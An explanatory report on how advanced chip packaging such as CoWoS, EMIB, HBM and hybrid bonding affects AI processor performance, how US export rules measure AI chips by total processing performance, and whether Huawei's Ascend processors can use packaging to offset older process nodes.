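# Advanced Chip Packaging and the Control of AI Hardware

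## What is advanced packaging, and how do export rules define an AI chip?

Advanced packaging is a set of methods for joining several pieces of silicon so closely that they work almost as one chip. Most leading artificial intelligence (AI) processors depend on it. Such a processor contains one or more large computing circuits, several stacks of fast memory and a layer of very fine wiring that connects them, in a package that fits in the palm of a hand.

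Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports to China of these processors and the machines that make them. Officials based much of that policy on the size of the transistor, the tiny switch from which digital circuits are built. Smaller transistors make chips faster and more efficient, and very few companies can make them. But designers can also improve a processor's performance without shrinking its transistors, by putting more silicon and memory in the package.

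### From design to finished processor

Several companies work on Nvidia's H100, an AI processor released in 2022. Nvidia designs the circuit but owns no chip factory, so it sends the layout to TSMC of Taiwan, a foundry, meaning a company that makes wafers to other companies' designs. US regulators use the term "front-end fabricator" for a company that performs deposition, photolithography and etching on the surface of a wafer, according to *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff. TSMC lays a film of material on the wafer, a silicon disc 300 millimetres across, projects the circuit pattern onto it with light, etches away what the pattern leaves exposed, and repeats the cycle for each layer.

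After several months, the wafer carries about sixty copies of the H100's circuit. Technicians test each copy with electrical probes and note the faulty ones. A saw then cuts the wafer into dies, which are pieces of silicon that each carry one circuit. A chiplet is a die designed to work with other dies inside one package.

An H100 die is of little use without high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of memory dies stacked vertically. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make HBM and sell it as finished stacks. The last component is the interposer, a thin layer of fine wiring on which the dies sit side by side. AnandTech's *3DFabric*, an article on TSMC's packaging plans, points out that an interposer can be passive, with wires but no logic, and that it can come from a different company than the processor.

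TSMC then mounts the H100 die and its memory stacks on the interposer while the interposer is still part of a wafer. It cuts up the wafer and attaches each piece to a substrate, a small multilayer board that spreads thousands of fine contacts far enough apart to connect to an ordinary circuit board. TSMC calls this process Chip on Wafer on Substrate, or CoWoS, after the order of the steps. After a final electrical test, the part goes to a company that builds servers.

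TSMC does this work in what it calls dedicated back-end fabs. Many chip companies instead hire an outsourced semiconductor assembly and test company (OSAT), such as the large firms Amkor in the United States and ASE in Taiwan. According to *Advanced Packaging and the Future of Moore’s Law*, a primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, packaging was for decades a labour-intensive step that added little value, and companies moved most of it to Asia for the lower wages and nearby electronics factories. The sequence matters for export control because no company has a complete AI processor until assembly, when the foundry's die is combined with the memory maker's chips.

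### How advanced packaging differs from ordinary packaging

Ordinary packaging protects a die from damage and corrosion and connects it to the outside. In wire bonding, the older method, hair-thin metal wires run from the edge of the die to the package. In the flip-chip method, the die lies face down on an array of solder bumps, which allows many more connections. A chart in Intel's *Embedded Multi-die Interconnect Bridge (EMIB) revolutionizes chip packaging interconnect technology* (2025) classes both methods as traditional, even when a flip-chip package holds several dies. The chart distinguishes advanced methods by the density of their connections.

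The density of connections between dies matters because, as CSIS explains, the number of transistors on a die grew exponentially while the number of wires between dies grew far more slowly, so fast circuits spent time waiting for data. Solder bumps in an ordinary flip-chip package are more than a hundred micrometres apart. Advanced methods reduce the spacing to tens of micrometres, and the densest reduce it to less than ten.

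The commonest arrangement puts dies side by side on an interposer, and CoWoS is the main example. TSMC has produced it in volume since 2012 and sells three versions, which TSMC's *CoWoS®* page sets out:

- CoWoS-S uses a single sheet of silicon as the interposer, up to about 2,700 square millimetres.
- CoWoS-R replaces the silicon with copper traces in polymer, with lines two micrometres wide. It has been in volume production since 2023.
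- CoWoS-L embeds small silicon pieces in a moulded interposer, only where two dies need very dense wiring between them. TSMC recommends the L and R versions for the largest packages, and L went into volume production in 2024.

TSMC measures interposers in multiples of the "reticle", the largest area that a lithography machine can print in one exposure, a little over 800 square millimetres. The H100 die nearly fills one. A designer who wants more computing silicon than that has to use a second die and make the connection between the two part of the processor's design. The customer list on the same page shows how widely companies used the method before anyone treated it as a strategic matter. It includes Nvidia in 2016 and, in 2014, HiSilicon, the chip-design arm of the Chinese company Huawei, which the United States has since put under export restrictions.

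Intel's EMIB does a similar job with much less silicon. Intel cuts a cavity in the substrate, glues in a very small bridge die that carries several layers of wiring, and builds further layers over it. Two neighbouring dies meet above the bridge and need closely spaced bumps only there, so the rest of each die can use wider, cheaper spacing. Power and signals from the substrate also don't have to pass through a full sheet of silicon. Intel has made EMIB in high volume since 2017 and reports assembly yields comparable to an ordinary flip-chip package of equal complexity, though that claim comes from sales material. A newer version, EMIB-T, adds vertical connections through the bridge because HBM needs a cleaner power supply than the earlier design provided.

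HBM is itself made with advanced packaging. The memory maker forms narrow copper-filled channels, called through-silicon vias, through each die and stacks the dies on a base die that manages data transfer with the processor. Each stack connects to the processor through a thousand or more parallel data lines. An ordinary circuit board doesn't have room for that many, so a processor with HBM nearly always needs an interposer or bridges too.

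Designers can also stack logic on logic. For the densest vertical connections they use hybrid bonding, which joins dies or wafers directly, copper to copper, without solder. The manufacturer polishes both faces until they are almost perfectly flat, presses them together so that the insulating material sticks, and then heats them until the copper pads expand and fuse. TSMC sells this kind of die stacking as SoIC (System on Integrated Chips). TSMC's *HPC Wafer Level System Integration* page describes two versions, one that places single dies on a wafer and one that bonds two whole wafers, and the dies may be alike or different. TSMC classes SoIC as front-end work, because it needs the precision of a leading wafer factory, and CoWoS as back-end work. Its back-end plants can mount a SoIC stack in a CoWoS package like any other die. TSMC therefore works on both sides of the line between making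 a chip and packaging it, which US rules use to tell a foundry from an OSAT.

### Nodes, and why EUV came first

A node is a generation of transistor manufacturing, named in nanometres, such as 7 nm, 5 nm or 3 nm. The number once matched a dimension on the chip but is now a label. The main features of a 3 nm transistor are several times larger than 3 nanometres, though a smaller number still means denser and more efficient transistors. A single package can hold dies from several nodes, so a product does not always belong to one node. In a conference tutorial, TSMC (2021) showed a processor split into chiplets, some made on the newest node and others on nodes one or two generations older.

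Printing finer patterns requires light of a shorter wavelength. Older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use wavelengths of 193 nanometres or longer, while extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nanometres. A factory without EUV can still print fine patterns by exposing the same layer several times with shifted masks. Each extra pass adds cost and a chance of error, and both grow with each more advanced node.

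This made EUV an obvious first target. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, sells the machines. They are huge, few in number and dependent on ASML's engineers, and no other tool does the same job at the same cost. A chokepoint is a supply-chain step that has few suppliers and no close substitute, is slow to replicate, and is within reach of governments willing to restrict it. EUV is an unusually clear example. From 2019 the Dutch government, under American pressure, withheld the licence ASML needed to ship EUV machines to China. Controls on DUV machines came later and were harder to arrange. The United States had to negotiate with both the Netherlands and Japan to align their controls, as the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) recounts, and afterwards extended its own rules to the multiple-exposure techniques that let DUV stand in for EUV.

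### What the controls of October 2022 were for

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces US export controls, issued *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* in 2022. One of the rule's two aims was to keep the most capable AI chips, and the computers containing them, out of China. BIS argued that China was using such systems to plan military operations, to design and test nuclear and hypersonic weapons, and to carry out mass surveillance, and that its policy of fusing civilian and military industry made it hard to tell civilian buyers from military ones. BIS reviewed most licence applications under a presumption of denial, but it judged applications case by case if they were for chipmaking items going to users in China with headquarters in the United States or certain partner countries.

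The other aim was to stop China from making equivalent chips itself. BIS put controls on manufacturing equipment and required a licence for any American who helped a Chinese factory make advanced chips. These controls relied mainly on the process node. For logic chips, the threshold was the 16 and 14 nm generation, which BIS justified on the grounds that chips with smaller dimensions run faster, store more and compute more efficiently. The phrase "packaged or unpackaged" appears repeatedly in the rule because BIS wanted to stop exporters from avoiding it by shipping bare dies. In 2022, BIS did not yet treat packaging as a source of performance.

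### How BIS measures an AI chip

BIS keeps a list of controlled goods, each with a classification number. Number 3A090, created in October 2022, covers advanced AI chips. Nvidia soon designed versions for China that fell just below the first thresholds, and a year later BIS rewrote the entry in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The new test rests on one quantity, total processing performance (TPP):

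TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second) × (bit length of the operation)

A multiply-accumulate multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. Neural networks spend most of their computation on this operation. The industry counts it as two operations, one multiplication and one addition, which is why the formula has a 2. In practice, a reader can multiply the data sheet's figure for operations per second, in trillions, by the bit length. The H100 does about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. A chip falls under 3A090.a at 4,800, and the H100 has more than three times that.

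Multiplying by the bit length stops a manufacturer from gaining anything by quoting a different format. A chip that does 300 trillion operations a second at 16 bits and one that does 600 trillion at 8 bits both score 4,800. If a chip's formats give different results, BIS uses the highest. It also uses the rate for "dense" calculation. Many AI chips can skip some of the zeros in their data, and BIS disregards the doubled rate that their makers advertise for this.

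Chips with a lower TPP can still fall under 3A090 if their performance density, the ratio of performance to silicon area, is high enough. The entry does not cover chips with a TPP below 4,800 that their makers neither design nor market for data centres. TPP does not depend on the process node, so a chip with a TPP of 5,000 falls under 3A090.a whether it is made on an old process or the newest one. Since December 2024, a separate paragraph, 3A090.c, has covered HBM.

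### How far the rules reach

Whether an export needs a licence depends on the destination as well as the chip. Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries, includes China, with Hong Kong treated as part of it, and the rules add Macau by name. Since 2023 the requirement has also depended on where the buyer is headquartered, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in a third country needs a licence just as its parent would. Bureau of Industry and Security officials explained at the time that Chinese companies could otherwise set up data centres abroad and train their models there.

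Chips that require an export licence can sometimes still be sold, and the policy on granting licences has changed over time. In August 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) approved sales to China of two weaker processors, Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308, on terms that gave the US government 15 per cent of the proceeds, according to the Congressional Research Service. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips bound for China and Macau.

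These controls would have little effect if they applied only to goods leaving American ports, since TSMC makes the H100 in Taiwan. The foreign direct product rule extends US export law to an item made abroad if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or of a plant whose essential equipment is itself such a product. Almost every advanced chip factory uses American tools and design software. BIS applied the rule to foreign chipmakers working for Huawei in 2020, wrote a version for advanced computing chips in 2022 and widened that version in 2023. The current version applies to destinations worldwide, and BIS kept that scope in its November 2026 rule, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

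US export rules apply to many chips made abroad, but manufacturers in Taiwan or South Korea have to apply them, often without knowing what product a customer's die will go into. In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave foundries a rough warning sign to look for. If a Chinese company orders a product with more than 50 billion transistors and HBM, the order probably needs a licence. The foundry can count the transistors on the die, but the HBM is added only during packaging. In *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), BIS addressed packaging companies directly, alongside the foundries.

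### Where a rule can apply

A government can set export limits at the factory, by restricting lithography machines and other tools; at the die, by node or transistor count; or at the finished package, by measuring what the assembled processor can do. Since 19 November 2026 the United States has also set one at the data centre. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence for AI chips going to any data centre that supplies "significant" computing power to companies from D:5 countries or Macau, with an exception for commercial recommender systems such as those of online shops. The threshold is an aggregate TPP of 12 million, or about 760 H100s. In its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the bureau explained that cloud computing had made it possible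 to use restricted chips without importing them.

Advanced packaging moves performance from the die to the package. *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, by Whitney, Schleich and Reinsch, treats packaging as a key example of how Chinese companies "design around" American controls by developing technology that avoids the restricted step. The study was funded by Applied Materials and Onto Innovation, two suppliers of chipmaking equipment, and such companies lose sales when controls tighten, but that does not make the argument wrong. If a Chinese manufacturer can use packaging to compensate for weaker dies, a limit on the factory or the die holds it back less than intended. How much less depends on how much performance can move to the package, and on whether a government can control the packaging step as it once controlled EUV.

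## What does packaging add to an AI chip, and what still comes from the transistor?

Designers use advanced packaging to overcome the limits of a single die. A lithography machine can print only a limited area at once, larger dies are more likely to contain a defect, and the path from a processor to memory outside its package is slow.

### The print-area limit

A lithography machine can print an area of at most 26 by 33 millimetres, or 858 square millimetres, in one exposure. AI processors came close to this reticle limit years ago. *NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture and B200/B100 Accelerators Announced* (Smith, 2024) lists the die of Nvidia's A100, a 2020 processor, at 826 square millimetres and the H100's at 814.

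Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, has two dies of roughly the largest printable size. According to Nvidia, a link that carries 10 terabytes a second (TB/s) joins them, and software treats the pair as one processor. Two H100s on a circuit board would together do nearly nine-tenths of the arithmetic of a B200, the standard Blackwell processor. But H100s exchange data at only 0.9 TB/s, and Blackwell processors in separate packages do so at 1.8 TB/s. Work that two dies have to share therefore goes much faster inside one package. The link takes up silicon and power on both dies, so All About Circuits goes a little far in concluding that such links have "negated" the print-area limit.

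### Yield, and what assembly takes back

A single flaw can ruin a die, and a large die has more room for flaws. If defects fall at random and any defect is fatal, the share of good dies (the yield) is

Y = exp(−A × D)

where A is the area of the die and D is the number of defects per unit of area. Take D as 0.2 per square centimetre. A die of 8 square centimetres, about the size of the H100's, then yields exp(−1.6), or 20 per cent. A die of 2 square centimetres yields exp(−0.4), or 67 per cent.

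Cutting a design into four small dies raises the yield only if the manufacturer tests the dies before assembly and throws away the bad ones. Without testing, the chance that all four work is 0.67 to the fourth power, or 20 per cent, the same as for one large die, since they cover the same 8 square centimetres of silicon. A wafer with room for 60 large dies would produce 12 that work. The same wafer holds about 240 small dies, of which about 160 would work, enough for 40 four-die processors.

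Assembly reduces this gain. Each small die needs extra circuits to communicate with its neighbours. If those add 10 per cent to its area, fewer dies fit on the wafer, a slightly smaller share of them work, and the wafer supplies enough for 35 processors instead of 40. The packaging plant must then attach four dies and, say, eight memory stacks to make each processor. If each attachment succeeds 99 per cent of the time, 89 per cent of packages work, which leaves 31 processors. At 95 per cent, only 54 per cent work, which leaves 19. A failed package also costs more than a failed die, because the good dies and expensive memory already in it are usually wasted. These success rates are illustrative, but they show how a company with poor assembly yields can lose most of the benefit of small dies.

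The formula also underestimates the yield of large AI dies. AI processors consist of many identical cores, and a manufacturer can switch off a faulty one and sell the chip with the rest. The full two-die Blackwell design has 160 cores, according to Nvidia's description of the later Blackwell Ultra version, and Lockwood lists 148 active cores in the B200, so a defect in one of the 12 spares does no harm. Yield can't have been Nvidia's main reason for using two dies, since each is still about as big as a die can get. Yield matters more to AMD, whose processors contain many smaller dies.

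### The path to memory

The H100 reads its memory at 3.35 TB/s, or about 1.7 trillion 16-bit (two-byte) numbers per second. Its circuits can perform 989 trillion operations per second, so to keep them busy, the processor has to use each number it fetches nearly 600 times.

In training, it often can, because the same model parameters work on thousands of words at once. This is harder when the model is producing an answer. Suppose a language model has 70 billion parameters stored at 8 bits each, or 70 gigabytes in all. For every token, or fragment of a word, that it generates for a single user, the H100 has to read nearly the whole model. The reading takes about 21 milliseconds, and the arithmetic takes less than a tenth of a millisecond. The user therefore gets at most 48 tokens a second, however fast the circuits are. Operators reduce the problem by serving many users together, so that they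 share each reading of the model, but NVIDIA still describes token generation as "fundamentally memory subsystem bound".

HBM eases this limit with its short, wide connection to the processor. The only other ways to speed up reading are to keep more data on the processor die, where space is scarce, or to drive fewer, longer wires much faster, which takes more energy.

### From H100 to B200

Nvidia's move from the H100 to the B200 is the industry's closest thing to a controlled test of packaging. TSMC made the H100 on its 4N process and the B200 on 4NP. Smith describes 4NP as a better-performing version of the same 4 nm-class process and notes that this was the first time in ages that Nvidia had gone without a major new node.

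Dense 16-bit arithmetic is a fairer basis for comparing the B200 with the H100 than Nvidia's headline figures, because both processors do it in the same way. The Blackwell datasheet from NVIDIA (2026) projects answers up to 15 times faster from eight B200s than from eight H100s, but that figure is unsuitable here because it also includes the effects of a narrower number format, faster links and new software. For 16-bit arithmetic, the datasheet and NVIDIA's H100 specification page both give the doubled rate that comes from skipping zeros, so the table halves it.

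| | H100 | B200 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense 16-bit operations per second | 989 trillion | 2,250 trillion | 2.27 |
| Compute dies | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Dense 16-bit operations per second, per die | 989 trillion | 1,125 trillion | 1.14 |
| Transistors | 80 billion | 208 billion | 2.6 |
| Memory capacity | 80 GB | 180 GB | 2.25 |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.35 TB/s | 7.7 TB/s | 2.3 |
| Maximum power | 700 W | 1,000 W | 1.43 |

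The B200 does 1,260 trillion more operations a second than the H100. Adding a second die as fast as the H100's would supply 989 trillion of those, or nearly four-fifths. The rest comes from each of the B200's two dies being 14 per cent faster than the H100's single die.

Blackwell's cores are much larger than the H100's, and Nvidia had room for them because it added a second die. The H100 fits its 132 active cores on one die, while each Blackwell die has 74 in use. The gain seems to come from circuit design if we compare only the cores, because the total number in use rose only from 132 to 148, while each Blackwell core does twice as many 16-bit operations per clock cycle as an H100 core, according to slides on Nvidia's design by Tirumala and Wong (2024).

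Each Blackwell die also has 30 per cent more transistors than the H100, a larger increase than the 14 per cent gain in speed. Some of the extra transistors probably went into features that a 16-bit comparison does not measure, such as 4-bit arithmetic and an engine for decompressing data.

The gain in memory bandwidth also has two parts. The H100 has five active HBM stacks and the B200 has eight, which accounts for a factor of 1.6. Faster memory in each stack accounts for the remaining factor of 1.44. Both processors have almost exactly the same bandwidth for each operation they can perform, so the additional stacks only helped maintain that ratio when the second die added computing capacity.

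The B200 draws 43 per cent more power than the H100, less than might be expected from twice the silicon on nearly the same process. At full load the H100 uses about 0.71 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for each 16-bit operation and the B200 about 0.44. Smith attributes virtually all of the efficiency gain to architecture, because the process barely changed. The larger area of silicon may also have helped. The power that a circuit uses in switching rises with its speed and with the square of its voltage, so two dies running at a lower speed and voltage can do more per joule than one running faster at a higher voltage. Other versions of the same processor fit that pattern. Nvidia announced the B100 at 700 watts, the same limit as the H100, with roughly 80 per cent more throughput. The fastest version, in the GB200, has 11 per cent more throughput than the B200 but uses 20 per cent more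 power.

Packaging can lower the energy per operation indirectly, by giving the designer more silicon, which can then run more slowly and at a lower voltage. The saving shrinks as the voltage approaches the minimum at which the transistors still switch reliably, and each further reduction in voltage requires more dies.

### Energy, density and heat

The energy a transistor needs to switch depends mainly on its size, structure and voltage, and packaging changes none of these for a given die. By contrast, TSMC has generally promised that a full new node will cut power by a quarter to a third at the same speed. Packaging also doesn't put more transistors on a square millimetre of silicon. Stacking fits more of them above each square millimetre of the package, but the manufacturer still has to make, test and power every layer.

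What packaging can cut directly is the energy spent on moving data. Published estimates vary with the distance, the voltage and the design, but the rough figures are these:

- on a die, about 0.1 picojoules per bit for each millimetre of wire
- between neighbouring dies on an interposer, from a few tenths of a picojoule to about one picojoule per bit
- between packages on a circuit board, around five picojoules per bit or more

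The link between Blackwell's dies carries 10 TB/s, or 80 trillion bits a second. At half a picojoule per bit, that takes 40 watts. At five picojoules per bit it would take 400 watts, two-fifths of the B200's power limit. Using that much power for a link between separate packages would be impractical, so Nvidia's link there is much slower. The low energy per bit between adjacent dies also explains why a data signal may use more energy crossing a whole die than passing to the next one.

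Heat is a harder problem for stacked dies than for dies side by side. The H100 gives off up to 700 watts. If all of it came from the 814-square-millimetre die, that would be about 0.86 watts per square millimetre, though the true figure is lower because the memory and other parts use some of the power. Two such dies side by side would spread twice the heat over twice the area, but if they were stacked, the cooler would have to draw twice the heat through the same area, and the lower die's heat would have to pass through the upper one first. Memory adds to the problem because its cells lose their charge faster as they warm up. Above about 85 °C they usually need refreshing more often, which takes time and energy.

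Designers therefore tend to stack a hot die on a cooler one. According to Tom's Hardware's *AMD takes the wraps off its Instinct MI455X AI accelerator*, the compute dies in AMD's newest processor, the MI455X, sit on top of dies that hold cache memory and wiring. This puts the hottest silicon nearest the cooling plate. Neither AMD nor Nvidia stacks one of its main compute dies on another.

### The newest generation

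The processors on sale in late 2026 combine newer nodes with more elaborate packages. Like Blackwell, Nvidia's Rubin has two dies at the print limit, but TSMC makes them on N3P, a 3 nm-class process, according to Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Rubin GPU Packs 336 Billion Transistors*. AMD's MI455X, launched in July 2026, has eight 2 nm compute dies hybrid-bonded to two 3 nm base dies. TSMC's CoWoS-L packaging connects these dies to twelve stacks of memory.

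| | Nvidia Rubin | AMD MI455X |
|---|---|---|
| Compute dies | 2 (3 nm-class) | 8 (2 nm) |
| Transistors | 336 billion | 320 billion |
| Dense 16-bit operations per second | 4,000 trillion | 5,000 trillion |
| Dense 8-bit operations per second | 17,500 trillion | 20,100 trillion |
| Memory | 288 GB | 432 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 19.2 TB/s | 23.3 TB/s |
| Power | 1,800 W assumed by Nvidia | undisclosed |

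The throughput and memory figures come from NVIDIA's product page for Rubin and AMD's for the MI455X. The power figures are less certain. NVIDIA assumes 1,800 watts per Rubin in the notes to its June 2026 datasheet, but Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance* cites an unofficial report of 2,300 watts. The same article puts the MI455X at about 1,700 watts, while ServeTheHome's *AMD Instinct MI455X Deep Dive* (2026) estimates from the power of a full rack that it draws more than 2,000 watts.

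Rubin is 1.78 times as fast as the B200 at 16 bits and 3.9 times as fast at 8 bits. Both have two compute dies, so none of the speedup comes from adding more. Because the dies could not grow much, Nvidia needed a denser node to fit 62 per cent more transistors into them. It also redesigned the arithmetic units to do twice as much per clock cycle.

Rubin is much more efficient than the B200 at 8 bits but hardly more efficient at 16. At 1,800 watts it uses about 0.45 picojoules per 16-bit operation, practically the same as the B200, while the energy per 8-bit operation drops from 0.22 picojoules to 0.10. Nvidia evidently used the new transistors for the narrow formats that AI companies increasingly use, so the 16-bit figures alone understate what the new node achieved. TPP, the measure regulators use, reflects the improvement because it is based on the format with the highest score. It is 36,000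 for the B200 and 140,000 for Rubin.

Rubin's memory bandwidth rose two and a half times without any more memory stacks. Each stack of HBM4, the latest kind, has an interface twice as wide as before, so the package has to carry twice as many wires from it. The remaining factor of 1.25 comes from running each wire faster, though Nvidia seems to have fallen short of the speed it wanted. Its preliminary June datasheet gives 22 TB/s, and the product page now gives 19.2 TB/s. Windows Report's *NVIDIA Reportedly Reduces Rubin HBM4 Bandwidth Target Amid Supply Constraints* repeats a claim that the memory makers had trouble reaching the intended speed. If so, the dies in the stack limited the bandwidth, and better packaging would not have helped.

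AMD's figures support the same conclusion. Its previous model, the MI355X, already had eight compute dies and 185 billion transistors, made on a mix of 3 nm and 6 nm processes, according to Wccftech's *AMD Instinct MI350 GPU*. The MI455X has 72 per cent more transistors, and it doubles throughput in most number formats and quadruples it in the narrow ones. ServeTheHome attributes much of this gain to the added transistors, and those largely to the 2 nm process, which also reduces the current that leaks through transistors when they are off.

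Packaging did more for AMD's memory. The four memory stacks added since the MI355X raise bandwidth by half, and the faster speed of each stack nearly doubles that, for 2.9 times the bandwidth overall. Capacity grew only 1.5 times, all from the extra stacks, because memory makers now struggle to fit more data on each die.

Packaging also lets AMD reserve the expensive 2 nm node for the compute dies, where it improves speed and power most, and keep cache and input-output circuits on 3 nm. Jon Peddie Research's *AMD Instinct 455X targets Nvidia's Rubin directly* adds that hybrid bonding raises performance per watt, which is plausible given how short the connections are. Nobody outside AMD can say how much of the improvement comes from bonding and how much from the node, because AMD changed both at once.

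### Have the gains moved to packaging?

CSIS makes the common argument that companies are turning to packaging for more processing power because each doubling of transistor density requires about twice the capital investment and physics makes further shrinking uncertain. The B200 fits this account very well, since Nvidia more than doubled the throughput of its best processor without a new node, mostly by joining two dies.

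Nvidia and AMD both paid for newer process nodes in their next generation of AI chips, and neither increased the number of compute dies. If packaging had become a substitute for smaller transistors, they could have stayed on their older processes and added dies. Their choice suggests that the two technologies are complements, meaning that each is worth more when a designer also has the other. One generation is not much evidence, though, and both companies may go back to adding dies later.

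There are good technical reasons to think that better transistors and better packaging make each other more valuable. Denser dies process data faster, so they need more memory bandwidth, which only advanced packaging can supply. Bigger packages use more power, which makes efficient transistors more valuable. Advances in lithography also increase the need for packaging. ASML's newest EUV machines, called high-NA, print finer patterns but expose only half the usual area, about 429 square millimetres. Designers who use them to make a processor as big as the H100 will generally have to join two dies.

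The value of packaging more dies together depends on what a buyer is short of. A data centre with a fixed supply of electricity can do no more computing than its available power divided by the energy per operation. Extra dies in each package raise that limit only to the extent that they lower the energy per operation, either by letting each die run more slowly or by saving energy on moving data. American companies building the largest data centres are often short of power, which is one reason Nvidia now advertises Rubin by its output per megawatt. For Chinese companies with power to spare but no access to the best transistors, a package full of older, less efficient dies may be worth its electricity bill.

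## Can older dies packaged together match a leading AI chip?

A country without EUV machines can still make 7 nm and 14 nm dies and join several of them in one package. AI work divides well among many circuits, so twice the silicon can do nearly twice the arithmetic. Memory bandwidth depends mostly on the memory dies and their wiring, and very little on the processor's node. Running the dies slowly, at a low voltage, recovers some of the efficiency lost by using older transistors. The finished product is larger, hotter and more expensive, but a government may accept that if it can't buy anything better.

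Huawei has built its strategy on this reasoning. In *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (2025), a speech to customers, Eric Xu, one of the company's chairmen, said that mainland China would lag in process nodes for a relatively long time and had to rely on the nodes it could use. He said Huawei would make up the difference by linking very many processors. Huawei's disadvantage in value for money is smaller than the node gap suggests. The research organisation Epoch AI assumes prices of about $20,000 for Huawei's Ascend 950DT and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300, a faster version of Blackwell. At those prices, a dollar buys the same memory bandwidth from either company, but less than a third as much 4-bit arithmetic from Huawei.

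### Huawei's Ascend processors

The Ascend 910C, Huawei's main AI processor in 2025, has two large compute dies in one package. It is a poor test of what China can make alone, because a teardown cited by Epoch AI found logic dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei had bought about $500 million of 7 nm wafers from TSMC through an intermediary, Sophgo, despite the export controls.

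The 950 series is a better test, because Huawei depends much more on SMIC, China's leading foundry, to make its dies. According to a Chinese report relayed by TrendForce, the process is probably SMIC's N+3, a 7 nm-class process that uses no EUV. Huawei sells two versions of the chip with the same compute dies. The 950PR is for prefill, the stage in which a model reads its prompt, and the 950DT is for training and generating answers.

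The table compares each Ascend chip with the Nvidia processor of the same year. The Ascend throughput and most of the memory figures are Huawei's own, the die areas are Epoch AI's estimates, and the 910C's bandwidth comes from Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined*. Epoch AI lists Rubin's bandwidth as 22 TB/s, an earlier Nvidia figure that the company has since lowered to 19.2 TB/s on its product page.

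| | Ascend 910C (2025) | Nvidia B200 (2025) | Ascend 950DT (2026) | Nvidia Rubin (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute dies | 2 of about 665 mm² | 2 of about 800 mm² | 2 of about 400 mm² | 2 of about 800 mm² |
| Process | 7 nm-class | 4 nm-class | 7 nm-class (N+3) | 3 nm-class |
| Memory | 128 GB | 180 GB | 144 GB | 288 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.2 TB/s | 7.7 TB/s | 4 TB/s | 19.2 TB/s (earlier 22) |
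| Dense operations per second | 780 trillion (16-bit) | 2,250 trillion (16-bit) | 1,000 trillion (8-bit) | 17,500 trillion (8-bit) |
| TPP | 12,500 | 36,000 | 8,000 | 140,000 |
| Power | – | 1,000 W | 600 W (950PR card) | 1,800 W |

Nvidia's lead in TPP grew from about 3 times to 17.5 times in a year. Rubin only began shipping in the second half of 2026, so the B300 is a fairer comparison for much of that year. The B300 does 6.75 times as many 4-bit operations as the 950.

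The 950 also has a lower TPP than the 910C it replaces. Its compute dies cover about 800 square millimetres, down from 1,330. Part of that reduction probably comes from moving the input-output circuits to two separate dies, which Lockwood's *Ascend 910* lists alongside the compute dies. Epoch AI thinks the main reason was yield, since large dies fail more often on SMIC's less mature process. Huawei replaced TSMC's silicon with a smaller area of SMIC's rather than a larger one, which suggests that packaging is not an easy remedy for weaker dies. TPP does not reflect some of the 950's improvements, including support for 4-bit arithmetic and links to other processors that are 2.5 times as fast.

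The cheaper 950PR also has less memory bandwidth, at 1.6 TB/s, half that of the 910C. Huawei calls its memory a low-cost form of HBM, but Epoch AI infers from a purported photograph of the package that the memory sits too far from the compute dies to be HBM, and suggests it is something closer to the memory used in phones. Prefill needs less bandwidth than generating answers, so using slower memory for it makes sense when HBM is scarce.

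The first 950PR card on sale falls short of Huawei's roadmap. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils new Atlas 350 AI accelerator* (2026) lists it at 1,560 trillion 4-bit operations a second and up to 112 GB of memory, while Huawei had planned 2,000 trillion and 128 GB. Huawei may be selling dies with some faulty cores switched off. The card draws 600 watts, according to TrendForce.

By September 2026 Huawei had deployed more than 1,000 large systems based on the 910C and had begun commercial deployment of 950 systems, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). A Chinese business article, 董's *华为全联接大会* (2026), describes those thousand systems as based on the 950. That is unlikely, because a thousand 950 systems of the size Huawei showed in July would need about a million 950DTs, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to make around 320,000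 in 2026. The first cluster of 950DTs started work only in November, according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026).

Huawei has since brought its next processor, the 960DT, forward by three quarters to early 2027. Huawei promises twice the 950's throughput, with 288 GB of memory at 9.6 TB/s, according to ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026). The 970 should double throughput again in 2028, to four times the 950's, while Epoch AI expects SMIC's process to become only about 20 per cent denser. Epoch AI therefore calls Huawei's plan "largely a packaging roadmap". If that forecast is right and nothing else about the design improves, the 970 will need 3.3 times as much silicon as the 950, or about seven dies of the present size. It would perform 8,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second, slightly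 fewer than the B200 did four years earlier.

### Wei Shaojun's 14 nm proposal

In November 2025 Wei Shaojun, a professor at Tsinghua University and vice-chairman of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, proposed using a much older node to match the performance of Nvidia's 4 nm processors. Geopolitechs' *Top Chinese chip expert* translates the speech. Wei argued that 14 nm logic and 18 nm memory, both made in China and joined by hybrid bonding, could perform comparably. He claimed that a computing centre doing 10²¹ operations a second would use 85 per cent less energy and cost 43 per cent less than with "traditional architectures", but he did not specify what process those would use.

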